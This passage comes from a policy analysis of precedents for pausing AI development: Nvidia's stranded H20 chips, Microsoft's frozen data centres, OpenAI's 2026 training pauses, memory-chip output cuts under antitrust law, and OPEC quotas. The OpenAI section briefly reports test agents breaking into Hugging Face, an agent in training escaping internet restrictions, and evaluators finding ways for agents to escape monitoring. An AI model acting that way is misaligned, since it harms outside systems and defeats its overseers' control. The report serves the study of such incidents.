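Governments and companies have already held back AI hardware on a small scale. In 2025 a US export rule left Nvidia holding chips it had made for China, and Microsoft stopped work on data centres it had already begun. In 2026 OpenAI twice halted training of its most capable models. These cases give some idea of what idle capacity costs and how soon its owners want it back, though none was a coordinated pause.

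### Nvidia's H20 chips

Nvidia designed the H20 to satisfy US export controls, which then limited AI chips for China mainly by processing speed. The H20 had about 15 per cent of the processing speed of the H100, an AI chip Nvidia launched in 2022, but its memory was faster, at about 4 terabytes a second compared with 3.35. Its low processing speed made it weak for training, but it was good for inference (running a finished model), which depends heavily on memory speed.

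On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The new limit covered the speed of a chip's memory and of its connections to other chips, where the H20 was still strong. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and for parts it had promised to buy. It reused some of the materials, and the charge came to $4.5 billion, about a tenth of that quarter's revenue.

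The lost sales were larger. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the rule took effect. It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, and it expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. Chinese companies had expected the restriction, and press reports put their H20 orders in the first three months of 2025 at $16 billion or more. Negotiators who announce a limit on chips well in advance should expect a similar rush.

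Nvidia recovered little of the write-down. In the quarter to July 2025, it sold about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million, or 4 per cent, of the charge. Buyers elsewhere could order better chips, so they had little reason to buy the H20.

Nvidia lobbied hard to reverse the rule and got American policy changed in about three months. In May Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, publicly called the export controls a failure that helped Chinese rivals. He met President Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences. In August the administration agreed to grant them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales did not recover, and came to only about $50 million in the quarter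 to October.

The H20 is an imperfect guide to a pause because Nvidia's other customers wanted more chips than it could supply. Nvidia's suppliers could switch from the H20 to other products, and a $4.5 billion charge hardly slowed the company. The suppliers would not have that option if a pause cut demand from every large developer at once. Nvidia's commitments to them are now nearly 90 times the H20 charge, so the lobbying would probably be fiercer too.

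### Microsoft's frozen data centres

Microsoft stopped at a much cheaper stage. *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin (2025), estimated that the company was freezing about 1.5 gigawatts of its own projects planned to open in 2025 and 2026. The sites already had power and permits. The likely cost of stopping explains most of the differences in how Microsoft treated projects at each stage.

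| Stage | What Microsoft did | Likely cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Letters of intent to lease space | Dropped well over 2 gigawatts | Almost none, since the letters were not binding |
| Groundwork on its own sites | Continued slowly | Small |
| Building shells | Stopped | Idle contractors and a later opening date |
| Cooling and electrical equipment | Delayed or cancelled orders | Low while suppliers have other buyers |
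| Signed leases, about 5 gigawatts | Kept | Rent for years on unused buildings |

Microsoft could still avoid most of the cost. Huang told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50–60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's equipment. At that rate, Microsoft's 1.5 gigawatts would have cost $75–90 billion to finish, with more than half going on equipment installed last. Some of the sites may have been for ordinary cloud servers, which cost less. Chips are also easier to redirect than buildings, because a company with a frozen site can install the chips it has ordered in a data centre it leases.

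The freeze barely shows in Microsoft's total spending. Its capital expenditure, including leases, slipped from $22.6 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $21.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025, then rose to $24.2 billion in the second and $34.9 billion in the third. The industry as a whole did not give up 1.5 gigawatts either. OpenAI had begun to buy capacity from other suppliers, and Patel and colleagues linked Microsoft's slowdown to this shift and to faster building by Oracle, a rival cloud company.

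Microsoft was building quickly again within months. It had paused part of the work at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, around the start of 2025, but in September it said it would finish its data centre there early the next year and spend $4 billion on a second one. In October its chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised to increase the company's AI capacity by more than 80 per cent within the fiscal year. New buildings could not open in time to meet demand, so Microsoft signed contracts worth many billions of dollars to rent chips from smaller firms such as Nebius and IREN. Microsoft has not published restart dates for the frozen projects as a group, so the length of the delay at each site is unclear.

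More recent evidence from the wider industry also suggests that projects are less likely to be cancelled once companies have ordered equipment. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, found that most cancelled projects were at an early stage, often without finance or a grid connection. Projects with equipment on order or construction under way mostly stayed on schedule. SemiAnalysis's forecast of how much data centre capacity the largest cloud firms would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 per cent over six months. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts and has an interest in defending them, but it bases them on permits and satellite images as well as companies' announcements.

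By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 US states had filed bills to freeze data-centre permits. Four counties in Indiana did enact freezes, but according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, these affected no data centre beyond an early stage. Regulators did disrupt one well-funded project, Oracle's campus in New Mexico. Oracle expected it to be ready in the first half of 2027, but it needs a new gas pipeline, and federal officials ordered a full review of the route. SemiAnalysis now expects the campus to get its first power in 2029. Withholding a single input such as gas or power can therefore stop a project that its owner would otherwise finish.

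### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and developers adjust it towards the attempts that score well.

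The August pause was narrow. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*). According to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point.

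The second pause was broader but shorter. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on kept running. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, adds that OpenAI would abandon the run in which this happened and start a new one, so the compute already spent on the abandoned run cannot be recovered.

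OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it had first barred that training from live internet access, then set teams of AI agents to break out of the new restrictions and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the restart, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI had also said that it expected to "hit pause" again, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

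Other developers learned about OpenAI's pauses and restart late. OpenAI disclosed the August pause after its two weeks were over, announced the September one five days after the incident, and announced the restart 22 days after it happened. A company acting alone owes its rivals no notice, but partners in an agreement could not rely on reports that arrive three weeks late. They would also find it hard to check the company's claims about its safeguards. Reuters reported that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found ways for agents to escape monitoring inside OpenAI. The company told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

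The cost of each pause is uncertain. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. Outside experts told Forlini that the compute used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's compute imply a stock worth about $33 billion in 2026. Written off over five years, that stock loses about $18 million of value a day, so idling every chip for the 11 days of the September pause would have wasted about $200 million. The actual cost of idle chips must be well below that because ChatGPT kept running, and the delay to the next model probably cost OpenAI more.

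OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed what it did with the freed chips. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company "shifted resources towards safety", which could mean staff, chips or both. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. It also estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it covered, so some of the freed chips may have gone to monitoring.

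OpenAI's customers could have used the remaining capacity. Nine days before the September incident, the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because demand for Astra was outrunning its capacity. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) notes that the company had expanded its compute 9.5-fold since 2023. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman was discussing a joint voluntary pause with rival developers in the same week. A company that is turning customers away can compensate for a short halt to training by using the chips to serve them, provided the security measures allow it to move the chips to that work.

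There is less evidence that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paused anything. In August it told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that its safeguards prevent the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. A month later 北京商报 reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, frozen the configuration of some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed this or announced a delay to any pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, so its conduct in 2026 is not a precedent for giving up a large training run.

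### Moving chips from training to inference

Chips bought for training can usually serve customers instead, with little physical work. A large pretraining run links tens of thousands of chips at one site over a fast, expensive network, because they must exchange results constantly. A large model needs only a small group of closely connected chips to answer a user's request, so an operator can divide a training cluster into many independent groups, though much of the money spent on the network between them is wasted. The cluster can be far from its users, because a signal can cross a continent in a fraction of a second, while the model takes several seconds to write its answer.

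Switching chips from serving customers to training is harder for pretraining, since chips scattered over many small sites lack the fast links between them. It is easier for reinforcement learning, because much of the computing consists of running the model to produce attempts, the same operation as serving a customer. Both of OpenAI's pauses concerned this kind of work, so the chips would have been fairly easy to switch to paying customers, and easy to switch back. Inspectors who saw only that a cluster was running a finished model therefore could not tell whether it was serving users or training a successor.

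How much capacity a pause would release depends on how developers divide their compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. Most of the research spending went on experiments and other work rather than on the final training runs of the models it released. A pause covering only the largest runs would therefore free compute worth much less than $5 billion.

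If a pause freed a fifth of research compute, a developer with OpenAI's 2024 split could add $1 billion worth of capacity to the $2 billion already serving users, a 50 per cent increase. If it freed all research compute, serving capacity would rise to 3.5 times its original level. The split has probably shifted towards serving since 2024, as use of AI has grown. With an even split, freeing a fifth of research compute would raise serving capacity by only 20 per cent.

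### What the extra inference would earn

When one developer pauses alone, its freed chips add little to the market's supply, so they earn close to the going price. In a coordinated pause, every developer would release chips at once, and the price would have to fall until users wanted all the extra capacity. The next table assumes that, at any price, a 1 per cent cut raises use by about 0.5 per cent under weak demand, 1 per cent under proportional demand and 2 per cent under strong demand. Price and revenue both start at 100.

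| How strongly demand responds | Price, capacity up 1.5-fold | Revenue, capacity up 1.5-fold | Price, capacity up 3.5-fold | Revenue, capacity up 3.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly | 44 | 67 | 8 | 29 |
| Proportionally | 67 | 100 | 29 | 100 |
| Strongly | 82 | 122 | 53 | 187 |

With proportional demand, the extra chips add no revenue, because the lower price on existing sales cancels out the revenue from new ones. With weak demand, revenue falls, and the developers as a group would earn more by leaving some chips switched off. Each developer would still want to sell, for the same reason that a cartel member with idle factories wants to cheat.

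Demand for AI has probably been closer to the strong case. The price of a given level of performance has dropped steeply for years, while total spending has kept rising. But the models also improved, so it is hard to separate the effect of lower prices from that of better products. A pause would stop most of that improvement. At first, companies that are turning customers away could fill some new capacity without cutting prices. Those waiting customers might absorb a 20 per cent increase in capacity, but they are unlikely to absorb a 3.5-fold one.

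If only one developer stops training, it also has to keep selling an ageing model against newer ones. Under a coordinated pause, the best existing models would stay competitive for longer and so earn more in total. The leading developer would benefit most, and the others would give up their chance to catch up.

Training brings in no revenue until the finished model goes on sale, so any money a training chip earns from inference improves the developer's cash position this year, even at a low price. The developer loses out later, when it lacks the better model that would have attracted new customers. If investors had valued the company on its future models, its share price would fall at once.

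### Debt secured on chips

Some owners can't wait for revenue to recover, because they borrowed to buy the chips. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, arranged a $7.5 billion loan in May 2024, secured by its chips and customer contracts. Lenders in such deals rely on customers' payments to repay the debt while the chips still have value. A pause would immediately threaten the chips' resale price, but would threaten the payments only if customers failed or got out of their contracts.

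Suppose, as an invented example, that a chip and its share of the server and network cost $40,000, and the owner borrows 70 per cent of that over four years at 10 per cent interest. The loan payments come to about $8,800 a year, or $1.01 an hour if the chip is always in use, and electricity adds about $0.11 an hour. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the rent could fall by 44 per cent and still cover the loan and electricity. It would have to fall by about 94 per cent before switching the chip off saved money.

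If rents fell in step with the prices in the table above, a 1.5-fold rise in capacity would cut the rent to $1.33 with proportional demand, which still covers the debt. With weak demand, the rent would fall to $0.89 and the owner would default. If capacity rose 3.5-fold, the owner would default even with strong demand, at a rent of $1.07. The chip would keep running in every case, because even the lowest rent, about $0.16, exceeds the cost of electricity. These figures leave out staff, repairs and the building, so a real owner would have trouble repaying the debt after a smaller fall in rent.

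Long contracts would delay the defaults. A developer that has rented a cluster on take-or-pay terms owes the money whether or not it uses the chips, so the owner and its lenders are safe as long as the developer can pay. Many small cloud firms depend on a few large customers, so dozens of loans could go bad if one or two developers became insolvent. A developer struggling to pay would push to renegotiate, and its lenders would have a strong reason to ask governments to end the pause.

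Lenders that seized the chips could sell them to a developer outside the agreement unless its terms restricted such sales. Negotiators would therefore need to require that chips be registered by location and that the terms bind later owners, so that a bankruptcy could not put a training cluster beyond inspectors' reach.

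## Memory chips: how three producers cut output in a glut

In 2022 and 2023 the three companies that make most of the world's memory chips, Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, left much of their capacity idle until prices recovered. Their factories use many of the same tools as TSMC's, and today they supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI chips. No government ordered the cuts, but buyers of memory chips allege in an American court that the companies secretly agreed to restrict supply. The same antitrust law would apply to AI developers who agreed to stop training.

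### Why memory makers build too much

The companies mainly sell dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which holds the data a computer is working on, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. Manufacturers follow common standards, so a buyer can swap one firm's chip for another's without changing anything else in the machine. A company with too much stock can therefore sell it by undercutting its rivals. PYMNTS notes that in a glut, chips often sell for less than they cost to make.

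Gluts start because new capacity takes years to build. Companies decide to expand when prices are high, and because they all see the same prices, their new capacity tends to arrive together. Even a company that builds nothing makes more memory each year, because each new manufacturing process fits more bits of data onto a wafer. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) put long-run growth in DRAM demand at around 15 per cent a year, but expected growth in 2023 was only about 5 per cent. If supply had still grown by 15 per cent, the industry would have had almost 10 per cent too much DRAM within a year. Customers with full warehouses widen the gap, because they stop buying until they have used up their stock.

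Idling a fab saves little of its cost, because the depreciation continues. Micron's *Form 10-Q* (2023) shows $3.9 billion of depreciation and amortisation for the half-year to early March 2023, against a cost of goods sold of $8.1 billion. Micron lost $5.8 billion over the full financial year to August, yet its operations generated $1.6 billion in cash. Most of its plant was still worth running if the company ignored the effect of its output on prices.

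### The glut of 2022–23

Sales of computers and phones fell in 2022, and data centres used up their existing memory before ordering more. SK hynix reported that prices dropped 20 per cent in the third quarter. Micron was the first to respond, announcing in September, in a statement carried by TechPowerUp, that it would spend nearly 50 per cent less on wafer-processing equipment than the year before. On 26 October SK hynix (2022) said it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half and gradually make fewer of its less profitable chips. An analyst quoted by Yole Group expected the lower investment to take about six months to affect output.

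Samsung, the largest of the three, refused to follow. "We are not considering an artificial production cut," its executive Han Jin-man said the next day, according to The Star's *As earnings plunge, Samsung says chip demand may recover in late 2023* (2022). He also defended Samsung's investment plan, which included 47.7 trillion won (about $35 billion) for semiconductors that year. In Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Proud of Cost Competitiveness*, he pointed out that spending in the next year would not turn directly into output that year. He was right about the lead time, but Samsung also held out to take market share from its rivals, as Deccan Herald reported.

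In November Micron went further and cut its wafer starts, the number of wafers it begins to process, by 20 per cent. SemiAnalysis judged that Micron's two rivals were cutting far less and that Micron was losing some market share as a result. In December Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, called the mismatch between supply and demand the worst in 13 years, according to Fortune (2022). The company also announced a restructuring with job cuts that month.

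After resisting cuts, Samsung announced on 7 April 2023 that it would reduce output of products it already had in sufficient supply, but its *1Q 2023 Pre-Earnings Guidance* (2023) gave no figure. Its inventory had grown to 52.2 trillion won, and its chip business had just made its first quarterly loss in more than a decade. Analysts estimated the cut at around 25 per cent, according to SamMobile's *Samsung could cut production of memory chips by 25%* (2023). Investors welcomed the announcement, and Samsung's shares rose 4.7 per cent that day, Kim and Hwang reported in *Samsung's chip output cut* (2023).

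Micron deepened its own cut to nearly 30 per cent in June. Its DRAM prices still fell by about 7 to 9 per cent in the following quarter, but in late September Mehrotra told investors that prices had reached the bottom. SK hynix (2024) reported a profit for the last quarter of 2023, its first in a year, and Samsung (2024) reported that its DRAM business was also profitable again. The recovery came about a year after the first cuts and six to nine months after Samsung began cutting.

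Samsung's semiconductor division lost about 15 trillion won ($11 billion) in 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Annual Operating Profit 6.5 Trillion KRW*. SK hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won ($6 billion), and Micron made an operating loss of $4.8 billion in its financial year. It is hard to tell how much the cuts shortened the glut, because other things changed too. Micron also credited growing demand and customers who had run down their stocks. SK hynix's sales of its newest HBM rose more than fivefold in 2023 as orders for AI servers grew.

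### Idling a fab and closing one

The companies idled production lines but kept their fabs. Idling a line means starting fewer wafers while leaving most of the tools in place. The company still pays to maintain the clean room and keep skilled staff, but it can restart without building anything. Closing a fab saves more money, but the company sells the tools and loses the engineers, so returning to production is slow and expensive.

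| Company | What it cut | What it kept or increased |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | Nearly 30 per cent of wafer starts, about half its spending on wafer equipment, some jobs | Its fabs, research spending, plans for new fabs in Idaho and New York |
| SK hynix | More than half its investment, output of less profitable chips | Development of its newest memory, including HBM |
| Samsung | Output of chips in ample supply, by perhaps a quarter | Investment in infrastructure, a larger share of investment for research |

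Micron borrowed during the glut so that it could keep its factories and continue developing its next products. According to Micron's *Further reducing wafer starts to approach 30% in both DRAM and NAND* (2023), its property and equipment had a book value of $38.7 billion in June 2023, slightly more than in September 2022. Over the same nine months, its long-term debt nearly doubled to $13 billion, and it spent 5 per cent more on research than a year earlier.

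Samsung also used a larger share of its lines for engineering runs, which process wafers to test and improve manufacturing. These runs reduce sales now but help the company make better chips later. A developer under a cap on large training runs could similarly use the freed chips for small experiments that make its next large run more efficient. The cap would then delay the next model by less than the length of the pause.

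Micron moved some of its idle tools to its newest lines, where each wafer needs more processing steps, so the same tools can handle fewer wafers. By September 2023 it described the loss of wafer capacity as structural and expected wafer starts to stay well below 2022 levels for the foreseeable future. It also warned that adding capacity back would take a long time.

HBM reduced the supply of ordinary memory further. The HBM chips then entering production took up about twice as much of a wafer as ordinary DRAM of the same capacity. A company that moved 20 per cent of its wafers to HBM would make 20 per cent less ordinary memory and about 10 per cent fewer bits in total, even if every HBM chip worked.

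When AI demand rose, the companies expanded HBM first. SK hynix planned to keep any increase in its 2024 investment small. Buyers now suing the three companies say that DRAM prices later rose 697 per cent in 18 months while none of the companies meaningfully expanded conventional capacity, and that Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new plants. The companies do not publish their wafer starts, so outsiders cannot say exactly when the idle lines restarted. By 2026 memory was scarce enough for Nvidia to commit to buying it years ahead. Negotiators who wanted to idle one kind of chip line would need to specify what the owner could do with its tools, or the owner might convert them to make a more valuable product.

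### The earlier cartel and the bankruptcies

Two decades before this glut, memory makers did secretly agree on prices. According to the Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005), the companies used meetings and conversations to set price levels for six computer makers, including Dell, Apple and IBM. They then quoted those prices and exchanged sales figures to check that everyone was complying. The American charge against Samsung covers April 1999 to June 2002, and the European Commission later dated the start of the cartel to July 1998.

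Hynix (now SK hynix) paid a fine of $185 million, and the German company Infineon paid $160 million. With Samsung's $300 million and smaller fines on individuals, the total had passed $646 million by October 2005, about 8 per cent of the value of DRAM sold in the United States in 2004. Four Infineon executives served prison terms of four to six months, and three Samsung executives also agreed to serve time (Department of Justice, *Three Samsung Executives Agree To Plead Guilty, Serve Jail Time*, 2006). Micron paid no criminal fine because it cooperated under the department's leniency policy, which offers immunity to the first company that confesses and so gives each cartel member another reason to report the others.

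The cartel coordinated prices but not capacity, as one would expect from Osborne and Pitchik's model. It did not prevent a severe slump in 2001, when the industry had far more factory capacity than it could use profitably.

Bankruptcies later reduced the number of producers. Infineon had spun off its memory business as Qimonda, which filed for insolvency in January 2009 after prices collapsed again. Elpida, Japan's last large DRAM maker, sought bankruptcy protection in February 2012, and Micron bought it in 2013. By the third quarter of 2025, according to the buyers' complaint, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had more than 91 per cent of global DRAM revenue.

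The losses that ruined Qimonda and Elpida left fewer companies to decide how much memory to make, but much of the failed companies' equipment stayed in use. Micron kept Elpida's main fab in Hiroshima running, and Texas Instruments bought tools from Qimonda's American fab to make other kinds of chips.

### When holding back pays

An invented example shows why three firms could cut output and why one of them might hold out. Each firm can make 100 units at an avoidable cost of 6 per unit, and has 500 in depreciation however much it makes. The price is 10 if all three run at full capacity, and it rises by 0.15 for each 1 per cent cut in total output. Any firm that cuts output cuts it by 25 per cent.

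| Firms that cut | Price | Profit of each firm that cuts | Profit of each firm that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | – | −100 |
| One | 11.25 | −106 | 25 |
| Two | 12.50 | −13 | 150 |
| All three | 13.75 | 81 | – |

A firm that cuts alone does slightly worse than before, so it will cut only if it expects others to follow. Once two have cut, the third earns 150 by holding out and only 81 by joining, which is roughly the choice Samsung faced in the winter of 2022–23. Holding out stops being profitable if the other two lose patience and return to full output, because all three then lose 100. By the compliance condition, the third firm needs a discount factor of only about 0.28 to prefer cutting. Samsung also had to deal with its own unsold stock.

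The result in this example depends heavily on the low price. If the price at full output were 20, with each 1 per cent cut raising it by 0.30, the threshold would be about 0.58. Each unit a firm gave up would have earned a healthy profit, so cutting output would cost more and a return to full output would be a weaker threat. Memory makers cut output when they were losing money on what they sold, whereas AI chip fabs are now full and highly profitable, so their owners would find it much harder to do the same.

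Having only three producers also helped. Each was large enough for its own decision to move the price noticeably, and Samsung could not assume that the other two would keep cutting output if it did not. A firm with 2 per cent of the market would gain almost nothing by cutting and would lose little if the others eventually stopped cutting.

Each company could also see what the others were doing. They reported investment, inventories and changes in sales volume every quarter, and buyers and traders tracked memory prices more often. A company that secretly raised output could not have hidden the increase for long, because it had to sell the extra chips. AI developers, however, can keep a new model for internal use, so a breach of a training cap might never show up in a market.

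All three companies also wanted higher prices, and they got them within about a year. A developer that paused training would not see the benefit in its quarterly reports.

### Copying a rival and agreeing with one

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may still see a rival cut output and independently decide to do the same, which lawyers call conscious parallelism. Buyers who sue without direct evidence of an agreement must therefore point to "plus factors", additional facts that suggest one.

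Federal courts have twice declined to infer an agreement from parallel production cuts, according to *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits* (James, 2026). One case concerned supply restrictions by the same three companies between 2016 and 2018. A judge dismissed it in 2020, finding a conspiracy no more plausible than similar businesses choosing similar strategies, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022.

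On 14 November 2026 Judge Noël Wise allowed a new suit to go ahead, according to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026). She ruled only that the buyers' allegations, if true, plausibly suggest an agreement. The companies' answers are due on 7 December, and no court has found that they conspired in 2022 or since.

Wise's ruling helps distinguish companies copying each other from companies agreeing to act together. Samsung's delay of four and a half months did not defeat the claim that the companies had acted in parallel. The shift to HBM was not suspicious in itself, because HBM was more profitable. Wise also found that the companies' public statements to investors did not help the buyers' case, and she did not rely on the companies' meetings at trade conferences.

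Wise gave more weight to choices that looked unwise for a company acting alone. According to the complaint, all three companies decided in the same quarter to stop making DDR4, an older kind of DRAM still in wide use, and did not expand conventional output despite record prices. They signed long contracts for HBM, while Samsung and SK hynix reportedly refused such contracts to major buyers of ordinary DRAM. On the delayed fabs, Wise drew on an earlier case about oil refineries, whose capacity is also hard to reverse. She found strong support for the buyers' case in the near-identical questions that the companies allegedly began asking customers in January 2026.

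A coordinated pause would have several of these features by design. Developers would stop at about the same time, on the same terms, and give up work that each would find profitable if it acted alone. Verification would add to the difficulty, because developers who inspected one another's training clusters would be exchanging confidential information to enforce an agreement. In the earlier DRAM case, the Justice Department charged producers with, among other acts, exchanging sales information to monitor compliance, though for a different purpose.

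### Whether AI companies would need an exemption

A company can pause on its own, as OpenAI did, and its rivals can follow without breaking this law. A joint pause like the one Sam Altman was reportedly discussing with other developers is riskier, because even an unsigned, informal understanding can count as an agreement.

Safety may not be a good enough defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Developers could reply that a training cap resembles a technical safety standard, which American courts often assess by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. They would still be selling their existing models and competing on price. That argument might succeed,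 but private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses, so a cautious company would want legal protection before signing.

European law provides more explicitly for agreements with wider benefits. In 1999 the European Commission exempted an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing their least energy-efficient models. But in 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total after they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An AI pause would partly resemble both agreements, since developers would be giving up a product they considered harmful and also agreeing to slow technical progress.

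American companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. Such a letter would not stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, because it lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The federal government used this power in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. Congress could also write an exemption for AI safety agreements, or impose the cap itself, in which case developers would not need to agree with one another.

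An informal sequence of separate pauses would therefore need no exemption, but a binding pause with inspections and penalties would probably need one unless governments required the pause. Protection in the United States alone would not be enough for companies that operate worldwide, because other jurisdictions can punish the same conduct. Samsung, Hynix and Infineon paid fines in both the United States and Europe for the same DRAM cartel.

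## Oil: OPEC's quotas and the departure of the United Arab Emirates in 2026

Governments can agree openly to hold back output, without the antitrust risk that memory makers face. Members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) have done so through production quotas since 1982. At the end of 2016 ten other producers, of which Russia was the largest, joined them in a wider group called OPEC+. On 1 May 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) left both groups. It had belonged to OPEC for 59 years and had spent heavily on oil capacity that its quota did not let it use. An AI pause could come under the same strain if its members kept building fabs and data centres.

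### How the quotas work

Oil ministers set the quotas at meetings a few times a year. Kemp and Van Doren (2023), in *OPEC Theater*, describe the process as opaque, though there are signs that a member's production capacity counts. Since 2020 the ministers have usually calculated quotas from a baseline. In April 2020, after the pandemic had sharply reduced demand for oil, most members agreed to cut 23 per cent from their October 2018 production. The UAE had produced 3.17 million barrels a day that month, so its quota fell to about 2.4 million. Capacity that a member had added since October 2018 did not raise its quota.

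OPEC has no inspectors. It judges members mainly by "secondary sources", an average of estimates by trade journals, consultancies and government agencies, which track tankers, pipelines and refineries from outside. A member that exceeds its quota is supposed to compensate by producing less than its quota later. For example, a member that was 100,000 barrels a day over for three months could stay 50,000 under for six. The UAE accepted make-up cuts from October 2025 to June 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *UAE exits Opec to prioritize capacity over quotas*. But nobody can force a member to make these cuts, and Iraq and Kazakhstan have repeatedly postponed theirs.

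Most OPEC members have little spare capacity, which usually means extra output that could start within 30 days and continue for at least 90. Between 2003 and 2022, Saudi Arabia used 84 per cent of its capacity on average, Kuwait 89 per cent and the UAE 92.5 per cent, by Kemp and Van Doren's calculations. Six other long-standing members together used more than 98 per cent.

Saudi Arabia has therefore carried most of the burden and has sometimes refused to. In the early 1980s it cut its own output to support the price while other members exceeded their quotas. Its production fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to under 2.5 million in the summer of 1985. It then more than doubled production in 1986 (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). The price of oil fell from more than $40 a barrel in 1981 to below $10 in 1986, according to the *Handbook of OPEC and the Global Energy Order*.

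Flooding the market hurt the other members more than it hurt Saudi Arabia. If the price falls by two-thirds, a member already pumping at full capacity loses two-thirds of its revenue, while one that doubles its output loses only a third. In December 1986 the members agreed on new quotas.

Kemp and Van Doren doubt that Saudi Arabia is still willing to punish other members this way. But in the spring of 2020, Saudi Arabia raised output to a record after Russia refused to join a new cut. Within weeks both countries signed the largest cut in the group's history, though the collapse in demand would probably have pushed them towards a deal anyway.

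### Whether members comply

The best-known test of the quotas is *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), by the political scientist Jeff Colgan. He compared members' monthly output with their quotas from 1982 to 2009. OPEC as a whole overproduced 96 per cent of the time, and its nine main members exceeded their quotas by 10 per cent on average, or 1.8 million barrels a day. Changes in quotas explained less than 2 per cent of the month-to-month changes in output.

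Cheating alone does not make quotas useless, because ministers may set them low, expecting members to exceed them. Colgan therefore also asked whether OPEC members produce less than similar countries outside the group. He compared how fast 42 oil-producing states used up their reserves over three decades. After allowing for reserves per head, investment risk, type of government, war and sanctions, he found that OPEC membership made no statistically significant difference. He concluded that OPEC is mainly a political club whose members gain prestige from seeming to control the oil price. Members receive diplomats from about nine more countries than similar oil producers do.

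Michael Levi, then an energy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought Colgan had gone too far. In *Is OPEC a Paper Tiger?*, he argued that a government that has decided to hold back production has less reason to attract investors, so Colgan may have removed part of OPEC's effect when he controlled for investment risk. Levi also objected to treating a statistically insignificant result as evidence of no effect. In one of Colgan's tests, a difference as large as the one he found would appear by chance only about one time in four.

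Colgan estimated that OPEC members other than Saudi Arabia produced 6.6 per cent less than his model predicted. In 2009 that came to 1.6 million barrels a day, about 2 per cent of the world market. Levi and Colgan disagreed in *Does OPEC Matter?* about whether this was a lot. Colgan thought it would raise the long-run price by a few per cent at most, while Levi pointed out that an average over several decades can hide a much larger effect in particular years.

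Later evidence supports Levi on that point. Kemp and Van Doren also consider OPEC a political club, but their figures show better compliance after 2016 than before 2008.

| Average for OPEC members with quotas | 1993–2007 | 2017–2022 |
|---|---|---|
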